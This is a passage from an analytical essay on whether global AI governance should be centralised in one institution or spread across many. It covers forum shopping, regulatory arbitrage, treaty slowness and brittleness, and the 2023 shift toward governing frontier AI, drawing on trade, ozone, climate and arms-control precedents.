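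Coordination from below can eventually produce a central institution. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 began with talks among 19 countries and, by Cihon, Maas and Kemp's account, it and many regional, bilateral and sectoral trade treaties came together in the WTO. This took almost half a century, with long periods when governments switched forums or did nothing. Supporters of a central AI body can argue that one may grow out of today's patchwork, as Erdélyi and Goldsmith hoped, while opponents can argue that governments built up trade rules for decades without a central body. Much depends on how much time governments have to act on AI. The HFC dispute, which was far narrower, took seven years to settle.

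Maas has since written a book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). According to *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2026), it depicts a polycentric and fragmented landscape to which AI governance must adapt. Chesterman, reviewing the same book, accepts that such an arrangement leaves room for experiment and different values, but finds the picture too optimistic at a time when international law may have less legitimacy than ever.

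### How much the cases can prove

There have been few central global institutions, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp chose their examples without a stated rule, so another writer could pick different episodes and reach different conclusions. Some of their six considerations also rely on the same evidence. The trade system appears as a success under political power and coordination and as a warning under slowness. Their cases are best read as evidence of what can happen. The HFC episode shows that two treaties can work against each other for years, but it gives little evidence of how often they do, or whether a central body would have prevented it.

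A harder problem, which Cihon, Maas and Kemp acknowledge, is that the trade and environmental regimes differ in more than their structure. The WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund all had the express support of the United States, and they "may have simply manifested state power in institutional form". Eckersley lists major environmental agreements that lacked American support, including the Kyoto Protocol and the agreements on hazardous waste, biodiversity and biosafety. Trade therefore had both a central organisation and the backing of the strongest state, while much of environmental policy had neither, so comparing the two cannot show whether centralisation or American support made the WTO powerful.

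The backing seems to have mattered a great deal. In December 2019, two months before the New York conference, the WTO's own court, the Appellate Body, lost the quorum it needs to hear cases. The WTO's structure was as centralised as before, but the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

An AI body might have to start without the support of leading states. The United States had held up even a voluntary panel, and states with a technological lead have broadly opposed both a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. Cihon, Maas and Kemp warned that in such conditions a central body might add complexity and draw scarce political attention away from more experienced organisations. The ozone treaty shows how a leading state can come to want international rules. After the United States restricted ozone-destroying chemicals at home, American producers called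 for an international agreement so that foreign competitors would face similar limits. Strict national rules on AI might lead companies to seek international rules too, but the companies might equally lobby against the national ones.

Chesterman's objection to Maas's later book also applies to the 2020 papers. He argues that the design of institutions cannot be separated from the distribution of power, and that a few private firms now decide what frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) will be and when to release it. The conference paper treats companies mainly as experts who attend meetings or as lobbyists. Chesterman also thinks that major new global institutions usually need a crisis, as the United Nations needed the Second World War, though he counts the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action. None of the six considerations covers what leads governments to found a body.

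### The two recommendations

Both papers conclude that the result of centralising AI governance will depend on the exact design of the central institution. A well-designed one that covered a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but locking in an inadequate structure might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Governments that have put their effort into a weak central body may use it as a reason to block something better, and a public failure could discredit later proposals. Early choices also tend to spread. For example, the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol copied the targets and timetables of the Montreal Protocol, which had itself drawn on a treaty about air pollution.

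The comparison is lopsided because Cihon, Maas and Kemp weigh both a good and a bad central body against the existing patchwork, but a patchwork can also be designed well or badly, with or without arrangements for its members to consult each other. Their strongest warning, about lock-in, is a better reason to give any new institution a review date and a limited mandate than to have no institution, because governments can also become attached to a patchwork that suits them.

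Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected that fragmentation would probably persist for the time being, so their second recommendation was that researchers and officials closely monitor the existing institutions to see whether they were organising themselves or were simply inadequate. Governments could then decide whether centralisation was worth the risk. They proposed questions for this monitoring but did not say how much conflict, or how many unfilled gaps, would justify a central body.

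## Forum shopping and regulatory arbitrage: the case against many institutions

Cihon, Maas and Kemp listed forum shopping as a consideration that could favour either centralised or fragmented governance, but many critics of fragmentation object that a choice of institutions lets powerful actors escape rules they dislike. These critics often mean two separate practices. Governments shop for forums when they choose, switch or create the international body that will make a rule. Companies practise regulatory arbitrage when they locate their activity in the country with the lightest rules.

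Regulatory arbitrage and a multiplicity of international institutions can each occur without the other. A single world AI organisation that issued only recommendations would leave companies as free as before to move between countries with different laws. Ten rival organisations would make little difference to a company whose customers all live in countries with the same strict law.

### How governments choose venues

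In the 1990s John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos interviewed more than five hundred key people in about twenty areas of business regulation, according to *Methods of Power for Development*. Their chapter on forum shopping, *Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles*, in *Global Business Regulation* (2000), describes three options for a government that faces defeat in one organisation. It can move the issue to another organisation. It can leave, hoping that the organisation will change its policies to win back a large member and its money, as the United States did when it left UNESCO in 1984. Or it can pursue the same aim in two organisations at once, so that they compete to please it. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, faced such competition once the WTO also had authority over intellectual property.

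Cihon and colleagues add another tactic, creating a new venue. Scholars call this competitive regime creation when dissatisfied states do it to contest existing rules, and the term might fit China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. Braithwaite and Drahos also describe "forum-blocking", in which a powerful state keeps an organisation from taking up an issue. Their one clear example is copyright, which a UNESCO official told them was not a priority for that organisation.

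Any government can try these moves, but the United States has led most of the successful ones. Drezner (2007), in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, explains why having more institutions helps strong states more than weak ones. Each new set of rules is another possible basis for agreement, and strong states have the most say over which set counts because they are better able to found institutions and to punish those who ignore them. Drezner cites Emilie Hafner-Burton's finding that the human rights clauses in American and European trade agreements affected governments' conduct more than UN human rights treaties did.

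Overlapping rules also make it harder to tell who is breaking them. In the dispute over genetically modified food, the United States invoked WTO rules, which require scientific proof of harm, while the European Union invoked the Cartagena Protocol, which allows precaution without it. Each could say it was obeying the law. No treaty outranks another, so legal argument ends in stalemate and the side with more power to retaliate has the advantage. Poor countries, which already have too few officials to attend many meetings, also have too few lawyers to argue over inconsistent rules.

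Drezner concludes that the first well-defined regime in a field makes outcomes depend more on rules and less on power, and that adding more institutions eventually reverses this. He also doubts that a large membership protects an institution from being bypassed. In 1999 the United States bombed Serbia with the backing of NATO instead of the UN Security Council, and he judges that it lost little legitimacy by doing so.

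His argument is persuasive about what happens when strong states that have accepted common rules gain access to another venue. It applies less directly to AI, where those states have not yet accepted common rules. The human rights example also complicates the complaint, because the people those clauses protected gained from the change of venue, even though Washington and Brussels decided which rights to include.

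### Intellectual property: three forums and a return match

The long contest over patents and copyright shows Drezner's mechanism most clearly. Developing countries wanted the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) to deal with intellectual property in trade, because it existed largely to serve their interests and they held a majority there. Rich countries tried to move the subject to WIPO, which specialised in it but had little power to enforce its treaties. They then took it into the trade talks that produced the WTO, despite protests from developing countries.

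The 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) gave rich countries enforceable rules. *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell, 2010) describes the domestic changes that TRIPS required as profound and costly. The WTO offered market access in return, which neither UNCTAD nor WIPO could have done.

No AI body offers anything similar. A government that moves a discussion from the OECD to the G7 may change whose principles officials cite, but it does not change anyone's obligations. The choice of venue would matter as much as it did for patents if governments put AI rules into trade agreements or made the supply of advanced chips depend on compliance with them. The states that control the markets and the chips would then have the strongest position.

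After 1994 developing countries and campaign groups also changed venues, taking their objections to bodies dealing with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, where officials were more sympathetic. They obtained new treaties in some of these bodies and non-binding declarations or favourable readings of existing agreements in others. Weaker states could thus use a regime complex to challenge the rules, but most of what they gained lacked the WTO's means of enforcement.

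Their best-known success came inside the WTO. In Doha in November 2001, its members declared that TRIPS should not stop governments from protecting public health. The United States had wanted an exception only for poor countries with weak institutions and epidemics, and the European Commission's position was similar. Developing countries and campaigners won one that covered any illness. Members clarified the declaration in 2003 and agreed on a permanent amendment in 2005.

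Drezner asks why the rich countries did not leave for a friendlier forum. He calls the difficulty of switching forums "viscosity", and finds that the WTO's reputation and the link between patents and other trade issues both raised it for a time. He expects neither to last. In the following years the United States did write tighter patent protection into several bilateral trade agreements.

Supporters of a central body can point out that poor countries won their broadest concession in a forum where every member was bargaining over many subjects at once. But the concession was an exception to rules that those countries had never wanted, and their opponents had chosen the forum.

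### Leaving a blocked forum: landmines and autonomous weapons

Campaigners for arms control have also used forum shopping against the powerful. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and its members decide by consensus. In 1996 they tightened its limits on landmines but did not agree to a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and 122 of them signed the Ottawa Treaty in December 1997. Forum shopping here produced stricter rules sooner than the existing body could have.

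The drawback was that the largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, never joined, which later made the treaty harder for others to keep. Several European states have recently withdrawn because of the threat from Russia (Al-Monitor, 2026).

In 2013 members of the same convention took up autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They called for informal meetings of experts, which took place each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal expert group followed. By 2020 campaigners frustrated by slow progress were threatening to take the issue elsewhere, with Ottawa as their model. Cihon and colleagues thought moving it might speed up regulation, but might also encourage more forum shopping and produce weak or unimplemented agreements.

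The threat persisted in March 2026, when the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the convention's members could not agree. During that week's session, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft of possible elements for an international instrument rose from over forty to over seventy, according to the peace organisation WILPF. By August the total included 66 members of the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. UN transcripts show that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

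The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. On the opening day, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries worldwide in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The talks ended in the early hours of 21 November. The news report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) stresses that the 128 parties could not agree to negotiate a binding ban, although nearly a hundred countries wanted one. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate these weapons. The two accounts are compatible because the mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

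It is hard to know whether the possibility of a breakaway helped to secure even that much. The mandate gives moderate governments a reason to stay, and opponents can still withhold consensus later. If the majority left, it could probably adopt a stricter text, but the United States, Russia and Israel would be unlikely to sign. Many governments thought a landmine ban was worth having without the major powers, partly because it could stigmatise the weapon. Autonomous weapons may be a harder case, because a state that gives them up could face an opponent that has not. The European withdrawals from the Ottawa Treaty suggest that this fear can lead governments to abandon a ban.

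### When a company would move

A company gains from regulatory arbitrage only if its savings on compliance exceed the cost of moving plus the value of any market it loses by relocating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A regulates AI development and that an AI company there spends $40 million a year on compliance, or $200 million over five years. Moving its laboratory and staff abroad would cost $120 million. If it can still sell in A afterwards, it gains $80 million by leaving. If A's government buys only from domestic developers, and those contracts would bring a profit of $100 million over the same period, leaving costs $220 million, which is more than the company would save on compliance, so it stays.

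Now suppose that A's law applies to every model sold in A, wherever the developer trained it. Moving the laboratory would not free the company from the law, because it would still have to comply to keep its customers in A.

| Where the rule applies | What the company considers | Saving over five years | Cost over five years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development in A | Moving abroad and still selling in A | $200m | $120m | It moves |
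| Development in A | Moving abroad and losing government contracts | $200m | $220m | It stays |
| Sale in A | Moving abroad and still selling in A | $0 | $120m | It stays |
| Sale in A | Leaving a market worth $600m in profit | $200m | $600m | It stays and complies |
| Sale in A | Leaving a market worth $150m in profit | $200m | $150m | It withdraws |

The argument from arbitrage is therefore much weaker when rules attach to the place of sale, at least for countries with large markets. The European Union's AI Act largely works this way, applying to companies that put AI systems on the European market even if they have no office there. Small countries are still exposed, though more to companies withdrawing than to companies relocating. They can reduce this risk by pooling their markets. If three countries, each worth $150 million in profit to the company, accepted a single set of tests, the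 company would spend $200 million to keep $450 million. This would require a shared rule, but not a worldwide organisation.

Under some conditions, a large market's rules can also spread without any international body, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, explains two of her conditions: companies cannot easily shift their business away from the regulated market, and they cannot cheaply make a separate version for it. If the company in the example could build a special model for A at low cost, only A's customers would have the protection.

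Crum doubts that the AI Act will set the world's standard. AI's risks are less well understood than those of earlier digital technologies, much of the Act sets out procedures whose details officials still have to decide, and a few large companies may not keep dominating the market. He thinks it more likely that regulators will watch each other and copy what works.

A more serious gap in rules on sale is that they do not protect a country from a model that a developer abroad uses internally and never sells, or from one that criminals steal. If the main danger is an accident or misuse that crosses borders, the country needs influence over how companies develop models in other countries, and the arbitrage problem returns. Some 2023 proposals tried to address this by having an international body certify whole jurisdictions and having members restrict trade with uncertified ones.

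### What AI companies did from 2024 to 2026

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat regulation as a sequence of moves between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, the company complies, evades the rules or leaves the market. If the company evades, the government either tightens enforcement or tolerates the evasion. The simple calculation above leaves out evasion, which may be cheaper than moving. If a regulator cannot inspect a foreign developer, or lacks staff who understand its models, some companies may ignore its law even though it applies to them.

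Their real-world examples are uneven, and for relocation they offer a forecast that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which withdrew several safety and transparency requirements, may encourage companies to shift operations to the United States. Such a shift would be hard to observe among the leading developers, because most of them were already American. ACT's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* predicts instead that capital and talent will leave the United States if it copies European rules. ACT is a trade association that lobbies against such rules, and it can use this kind of warning to influence legislators whether or not anybody intends to move. Neither forecast is evidence that regulation has driven an AI laboratory abroad.

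There is better evidence that companies withhold products. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. The delays happened, but their cause is less certain because the evidence for it is the companies' explanation. Postponing a launch costs a company less than abandoning a market, and it puts pressure on regulators by disappointing their citizens. Apple blamed its 2024 delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, so an international agreement on AI safety would not have removed its objection.

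The most common tactic may be to influence the rules without relocating. Lancieri and colleagues assert that the French developer Mistral partly captured European regulation and that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, but they do not measure the effect in either case. The Irish case is still instructive because it arose under a single EU data protection regulation. Under that regulation, a company deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its European headquarters, so by choosing Dublin it also chose its regulator.

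Companies can also rely on their home governments. Crum notes that American officials have pushed back hard against Europe's enforcement of its digital laws, and that by 2025 this pressure, together with complaints from European companies and politicians, had led the European Commission to consider pausing the AI Act's implementation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues find in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that industry has gained extensive influence over discussion of general-purpose AI in the United States, and warn that this can lead to regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to private ends. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think tank report that Amazon and Microsoft helped support, adds that a state can monitor a few large companies more easily than many small ones, but is also more vulnerable to capture by them.

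Rules do not always sink to the lowest level. Braithwaite and Drahos (1999) found that races to the bottom and races to the top were both common across the areas of business regulation they studied. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to insist on their own rules where security or economic independence is at stake, and to cooperate in small groups elsewhere. They also describe a trade-off. As each country tightens and enforces its own rules to stop arbitrage, companies have to build more separate products, and everyone loses more of the savings of a single world market.

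### When one body would help

A central body would reduce forum shopping if governments lost something valuable by going elsewhere. The WTO has sometimes had this effect. The United States imposed tariffs on steel imports in 2002, lost the resulting case, and removed them in late 2003, although President Bush expected to lose votes by doing so. Drezner cites this as a sign that institutions can restrain the powerful. But he also describes how Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO ruling against the American ban on offshore internet gambling and could not make the United States comply. The winners in the steel case included the European Union, which could threaten damaging retaliation, while Antigua and Barbuda, with its tiny economy, could not.

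An AI organisation would probably work in a similar way. The benefits most likely to keep members in line are access to advanced chips, models and markets, and the states that control these are also the ones best able to leave. Inside the organisation they could bargain by threatening to leave, or keep a subject off the agenda altogether, since forum-blocking is possible even with a single forum. If decisions required consensus, a small minority could hold back the rest, as in the talks on autonomous weapons, and the majority could no longer take the issue to another forum. A central body would do more for weaker states if it took decisions by vote and members valued its benefits, but those are the terms strong states are least likely to accept.

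One body is a better remedy for arbitrage, provided that its rules cover development and that it includes every country where a company could plausibly build the models. For frontier AI, that list may be short, because few countries have the necessary chips, power and specialists. An agreement among those countries would prevent most of the arbitrage, even if no others joined. For ordinary products such as hiring software or medical tools, national sales rules and mutual recognition of tests would usually be enough.

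Common rules also need common enforcement, or companies will look for the most lenient national authority, as they did with European privacy law. The rules must also set a decent standard. Lancieri and colleagues think the greatest danger is that rules will be harmonised because companies persuade governments everywhere to leave them alone. An international body could make that worse if it capped how strict its members' rules could be. It would carry less risk if it set a minimum and let any member go further.

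## Slowness, brittleness and shallow membership: the case against one institution

A single body could stop arbitrage only if governments agreed to found it, kept it useful as the technology changed, and kept the leading AI powers in it. Cihon and colleagues saw historical reasons to doubt all three.

### Slowness

Cihon and colleagues take their figures on slow negotiation from climate and trade. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol and another eight to bring it into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 125 parties 91 months and produced cuts of 38%. (Other counts put the parties at 23 in 1947 and 123 in the Uruguay Round.) Cihon and colleagues add that agreement on new technologies tends to be slower when a few states have far more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far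 more than governments do. Both conditions hold for AI. While negotiations continue, the leading states and developers can settle questions through their own practice.

The trade figures seem to show that more parties mean longer talks, but the agenda grew as well.

| Round | Years | Countries | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | Tariffs |
| Dillon | 1960–61 | 26 | Tariffs |
| Kennedy | 1964–67 | 62 | Tariffs, anti-dumping measures |
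| Tokyo | 1973–79 | 102 | Tariffs, non-tariff measures, "framework" agreements |
| Uruguay | 1986–94 | 123 | All of these, plus services, intellectual property, agriculture, textiles, dispute settlement and the founding of the WTO |

The number of countries and the number of subjects rose together, so the rounds don't show which of them caused the delay. The Kennedy Round comes closest to separating their effects. It had more than twice as many countries as the Dillon Round and only one more subject, and it lasted considerably longer. But even there the number of countries is misleading, since the smaller developing countries did not have to cut their own tariffs and so had less to bargain over.

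Rose and Moser (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, examined a larger sample, 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part. Trade agreements since 1990 have also taken longer to ratify when they had more partners, while the depth of their commitments has made no detectable difference. The number of countries therefore probably matters in its own right, but it is a poor guide to how long any particular negotiation will take. Extrapolating from the number of participants in the first eight global rounds would have put the end of the ninth, the Doha Round, in May 2010, but in 2012 Rose and Moser still did not expect it to end soon.

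The Kyoto Protocol took eight years to enter into force, but the number of governments taking part had little to do with the delay. It needed ratification by enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States rejected it in 2001, it could not reach that threshold until Russia ratified in late 2004. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 had a similar threshold and involved much the same governments, yet it entered into force in under eleven months. The main difference was that Paris required much less of them.

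Some binding agreements came quickly. Governments concluded the Montreal Protocol less than three years after its parent ozone convention, and the two entered into force four months apart. The Ottawa ban on landmines took little more than a year from Canada's invitation to the signing. The fastest case, which may be the most relevant to AI, followed the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents with cross-border effects, and it entered into force in October. The convention covered one narrow subject, a disaster had just shown why it was needed, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to host the talks.

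Specialist forums can be slow too. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under an existing convention since 2013 without agreeing on a binding treaty. The slowness objection is therefore strongest against a new central body with a wide agenda and strict rules that needs nearly every major state to ratify it.

### Brittleness

Companies may capture a central body, since they would have to lobby only one organisation and a success there would count everywhere. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization (WHO) during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Several governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic, so the declaration released a great deal of public money. The illness proved milder than many had feared. In 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the continent's human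 rights organisation, criticised the WHO's handling of the pandemic, and journalists reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts behind its earlier advice on stockpiling flu medicines. An independent review committee concluded in 2011 that commercial interests had not influenced the WHO's decisions, but it faulted the organisation for disclosing its advisers' conflicts of interest too late.

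The charge of capture is therefore disputed, but the episode shows how much can depend on one body's judgement and how widely doubts about that judgement spread. It also supports plural governance, because some of the scrutiny came from a second international organisation.

Having many institutions does not guarantee protection, because those with the most money can send people to every meeting. Companies can do this cheaply, as the talks on the Council of Europe's convention on AI show. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies that took part. According to Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, company attendance fell considerably after a working draft came out in July 2023. Companies had realised early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them, and could spend their time elsewhere. Campaign groups stayed, but governments kept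 all non-state participants out of the drafting group.

A central body can also stop fitting its task without anyone capturing it. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which had great difficulty reforming who took part and how it made rules in the 1990s. Social scientists call this path dependence: early choices make later ones harder to change. Employers' and workers' delegates have voted at the ILO alongside governments since 1919, and they had little reason to share that position with newer campaign groups. The 2019 proposal for a UN regime on AI used this voting arrangement as a model. A body that gave AI companies and today's campaign groups a permanent vote might find it just as hard to admit whoever matters in twenty years. The ILO still managed some reform, however. In 1998 it adopted a declaration that commits every member, including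 those that have not ratified the relevant treaties, to certain basic labour rights, such as freedom from forced labour.

The remaining danger is that if a single body handles every AI issue, its collapse would stop work on all of them. Cihon and colleagues argue that a regime complex would fail as completely only if all its institutions broke down at once. This makes total failure less likely only if the institutions fail independently, but the same governments sit in most of them. A serious quarrel between the United States and China could stall a dozen forums as easily as one. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that both countries are abandoning initiatives to limit military AI.

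Fragmented governance also carries the risk that a weak body will survive and block a better one. Opponents of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, for example, can already argue that an existing convention is dealing with the matter.

### Breadth against depth

The Paris Agreement shows how governments trade strict commitments for wide membership. Each country sets its own emissions target, submits a new one every five years and reports on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. Negotiators chose this structure largely because binding targets would have needed the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, which nobody expected, whereas the president could join a system of pledges without asking the Senate. Cihon and colleagues observe that this choice weakened every other party's obligations.

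Even the Paris Agreement's broad membership was fragile. A US president could join without Congress and could therefore leave the same way. The United States withdrew in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026.

Governments made a similar bargain over AI. The Council of Europe's convention, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first binding international treaty on the technology. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and Britain, would not accept obligations on private companies beyond those working for public authorities. The European Commission wanted companies covered by default, with the option of an exemption. The American position prevailed, and each party chooses whether and how to apply the treaty to the private sector, although it must declare its choice when it ratifies. The treaty also excludes activities related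 to national security, at the Commission's insistence. The EU could give way on companies because its members were getting stricter rules through the AI Act anyway.

Governments had softened the treaty to attract the United States, but it still drew a limited range of countries. By September 2025 sixteen states and the EU had signed, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Uruguay, but China, India and Russia had not taken part in the talks. When Hoxtell wrote that November, the convention had not yet entered into force, although that required only five ratifications, and American ratification looked highly unlikely.

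A treaty can become stricter over time and still have many members. The Montreal Protocol became strict and nearly universal, partly because it gave developing countries a fund and an extra ten years to comply. The trade-off between breadth and depth is sharpest when a treaty imposes the same duties on everyone. For frontier AI, as with arbitrage, the number of members matters less than whether they include the few states where companies build the models.

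This is the reasoning behind critical-mass agreements, in which a group of states goes ahead once it accounts for enough of the relevant activity. The clearest precedent is in trade. In December 1996, 29 countries agreed to abolish tariffs on computers and other information technology, provided that participants covered about 90% of world trade in these goods. They passed that share within months, the cuts began in July 1997, and many more countries joined later. Every WTO member received the lower tariffs, including those that had promised nothing. The participants could tolerate this because outsiders accounted for so little of the trade.

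Applying the idea to military AI, Cihon and colleagues repeat a suggestion to split a comprehensive agreement into separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states might ratify at least a few. They also mention the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, through which the United States secured non-binding commitments from countries without targets under the Kyoto Protocol. Some scholars think the partnership helped climate policy by getting round a deadlock, though it closed in 2011.

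A country that stayed out of the 1996 tariff agreement made its own computers more expensive, but one that stays out of a limit on frontier AI could gain a lead over those that join. Because the United States and China are the only two states at the frontier, the others could not ignore the absence of either, and a critical mass for strict limits would probably need both. Where staying out brings no such advantage, as with a shared format for incident reports, a smaller group could start and let others join later.

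### Designs that might avoid these failures

Cihon and colleagues do not think central institutions are inherently brittle. They suggest sunset clauses, periodic renegotiation, modular expansion and regulation by principle as remedies. Governments have tried all of these, with mixed results.

A sunset clause makes an agreement expire unless its members renew it. The first emissions targets under Kyoto ran from 2008 to 2012. In December 2012 governments adopted a second set to run until 2020, but ratification took so long that the new targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day they covered. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required its members to decide, 25 years after it took effect, how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, and the states without nuclear weapons gave up a chance to press for disarmament at each renewal. A deadline forces a decision,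 but if governments can't agree, the rules lapse. For a safety body that may be the worst outcome, and it would be wiser to let the mandate continue while requiring a vote on changes.

Renegotiation has worked best in the ozone regime. Members review their controls at least every four years in light of scientific assessments. They can tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the protocol's list, by qualified majority if they cannot reach consensus, and have done so repeatedly. These changes bind every member without further ratification. But adding a new chemical needs a formal amendment that each government must ratify, which is one reason hydrofluorocarbons took so long to add.

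An AI body could use the same procedure to update technical thresholds, which date quickly. Maas notes in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* that the United States revised its definition of a "supercomputer" six times in under a decade, raising the threshold more than four hundredfold, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001. One government could make these changes on its own, but the definition would have been useless if a hundred parliaments had had to ratify each one.

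Modular design, the third remedy, usually takes the form of a framework convention, in which governments first agree on general aims and a standing conference, then add protocols with specific duties. The speed of this process varies widely. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) reports that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force eleven and twenty-two years after the climate convention. The biodiversity convention's protocols on biosafety and on sharing the benefits of genetic resources took ten and twenty-one years. Only the ozone regime was fast. The paper cites the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that the need for a framework convention is a sign of stalemate, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate as well.

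Villalobos and Maas still favour the design for AI, partly because states find it very hard to amend a detailed treaty after signing it. They propose a hybrid with specific duties where states already agree, vague ones elsewhere, and a list of protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. They would also reward compliance, for example with market access. The Basel Convention of 1989, also a hybrid, has detailed rules on moving hazardous waste across borders but left liability for damage to a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but two decades later too few had ratified it to bring it into force. Set dates for negotiation would not solve this problem, because parliaments could still decline to ratify.

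Regulation by principle aims for rules general enough to outlast particular technologies. The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime is still in use, which Hoxtell attributes to this approach, though the source for this is an official of the Council itself. Even so, Brazil did not join until 2022 and India had still not joined in 2024, partly because neither had helped to negotiate it. *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* adds that rules broad enough to stay relevant may be too vague for courts and regulators to apply consistently.

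Maas had grouped such ideas under the name "innovation-proof" governance in *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?* (2019). He distinguished two ways in which new technology can upset a legal regime. In direct disruption, a new capability does not fit the existing categories. For example, a ban on weapons that attack without human approval might not cover software that recommends targets so fast that an officer approves them without thinking. In indirect disruption, the wording still applies, but the technology changes the risks or what states want, so a limit they once accepted becomes harder to keep. Better definitions can help only with direct disruption. Maas offered considerations for designers rather than a definitive blueprint.

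The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 handles direct disruption well. It bans every toxic chemical that does not serve a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, whether or not the chemical appears on the treaty's inspection lists. The Novichok nerve agent used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not on the lists, but the ban already covered it. The ban did not stop the attack, and members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year. A test of purpose would be harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which can find the same software flaw for a hospital's security team or for a thief.

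*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* argues that no rule can stay unchanged while AI develops, and recommends modular rules with several triggers for revision. This resembles the ozone procedure, and governments can build such a procedure into a central body as easily as into a small one if they accept majority votes.

### The pace of AI since 2020

Cihon and colleagues presented their comparison in February 2020. If negotiations on an AI treaty had begun that month and lasted as long as Kyoto's, they would have ended in early 2023, weeks after ChatGPT made language models a mass product, and most of the text would have been written before then. If ratification had also taken as long as Kyoto's, the treaty would enter into force in 2031. Negotiations begun at the same time and as long as the Uruguay Round would last until September 2027. The European Union ran into the same difficulty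 with its AI Act. The Commission's draft of April 2021 contained no rules written for general-purpose models, and legislators added them before adopting the law in 2024. They could do so because they were still drafting, whereas with a treaty already out for ratification they would have had to start again.

If anything, the gap between technology and diplomacy has widened since then. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) describes capabilities that are hard to measure and evolve extremely quickly, while American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI only in May 2026.

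This record counts heavily against writing detailed AI rules into a treaty. It also supports having an institution in place before governments need one, as Erdélyi and Goldsmith argued in 2018. Governments that act early don't yet know what to regulate, while those that act late find the technology too entrenched to change, a dilemma the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Villalobos and Maas see a framework convention as a way round it, since governments can create the institution first and decide the specific rules later. A body can also be founded quickly, as the UN's scientific panel on AI and China's World AI Cooperation Organization have shown, but that is little evidence of how fast its members will accept binding rules.

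The nuclear case suggests that an existing body can speed up some agreements but not others. The International Atomic Energy Agency was 29 years old, with staff, members and procedures in place, when it hosted the quick talks that followed the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Governments still took until 1994 to agree on an international convention on reactor safety, and it has no penalties for non-compliance.

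## 2023: From all of AI to frontier AI

Governments agreed on the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents within months, partly because it dealt with one narrow subject. AI as a whole is much broader, and some had objected that it is too varied for one regulator. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues had responded by suggesting that a central body cover only high-risk uses, very advanced systems or computing hardware, but they did not choose among these options.

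The choice greatly affects the number of parties involved. A body for high-risk uses would deal with hospitals, police forces, carmakers and armies, and so would face most of the original problem. A body for advanced systems would deal with a few developers, and one for hardware with chip makers and data centres. The proposals that drew most attention in 2023 combined the last two: they would govern only the most advanced systems and use computing power to identify them.

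### OpenAI's proposal and the UN's response

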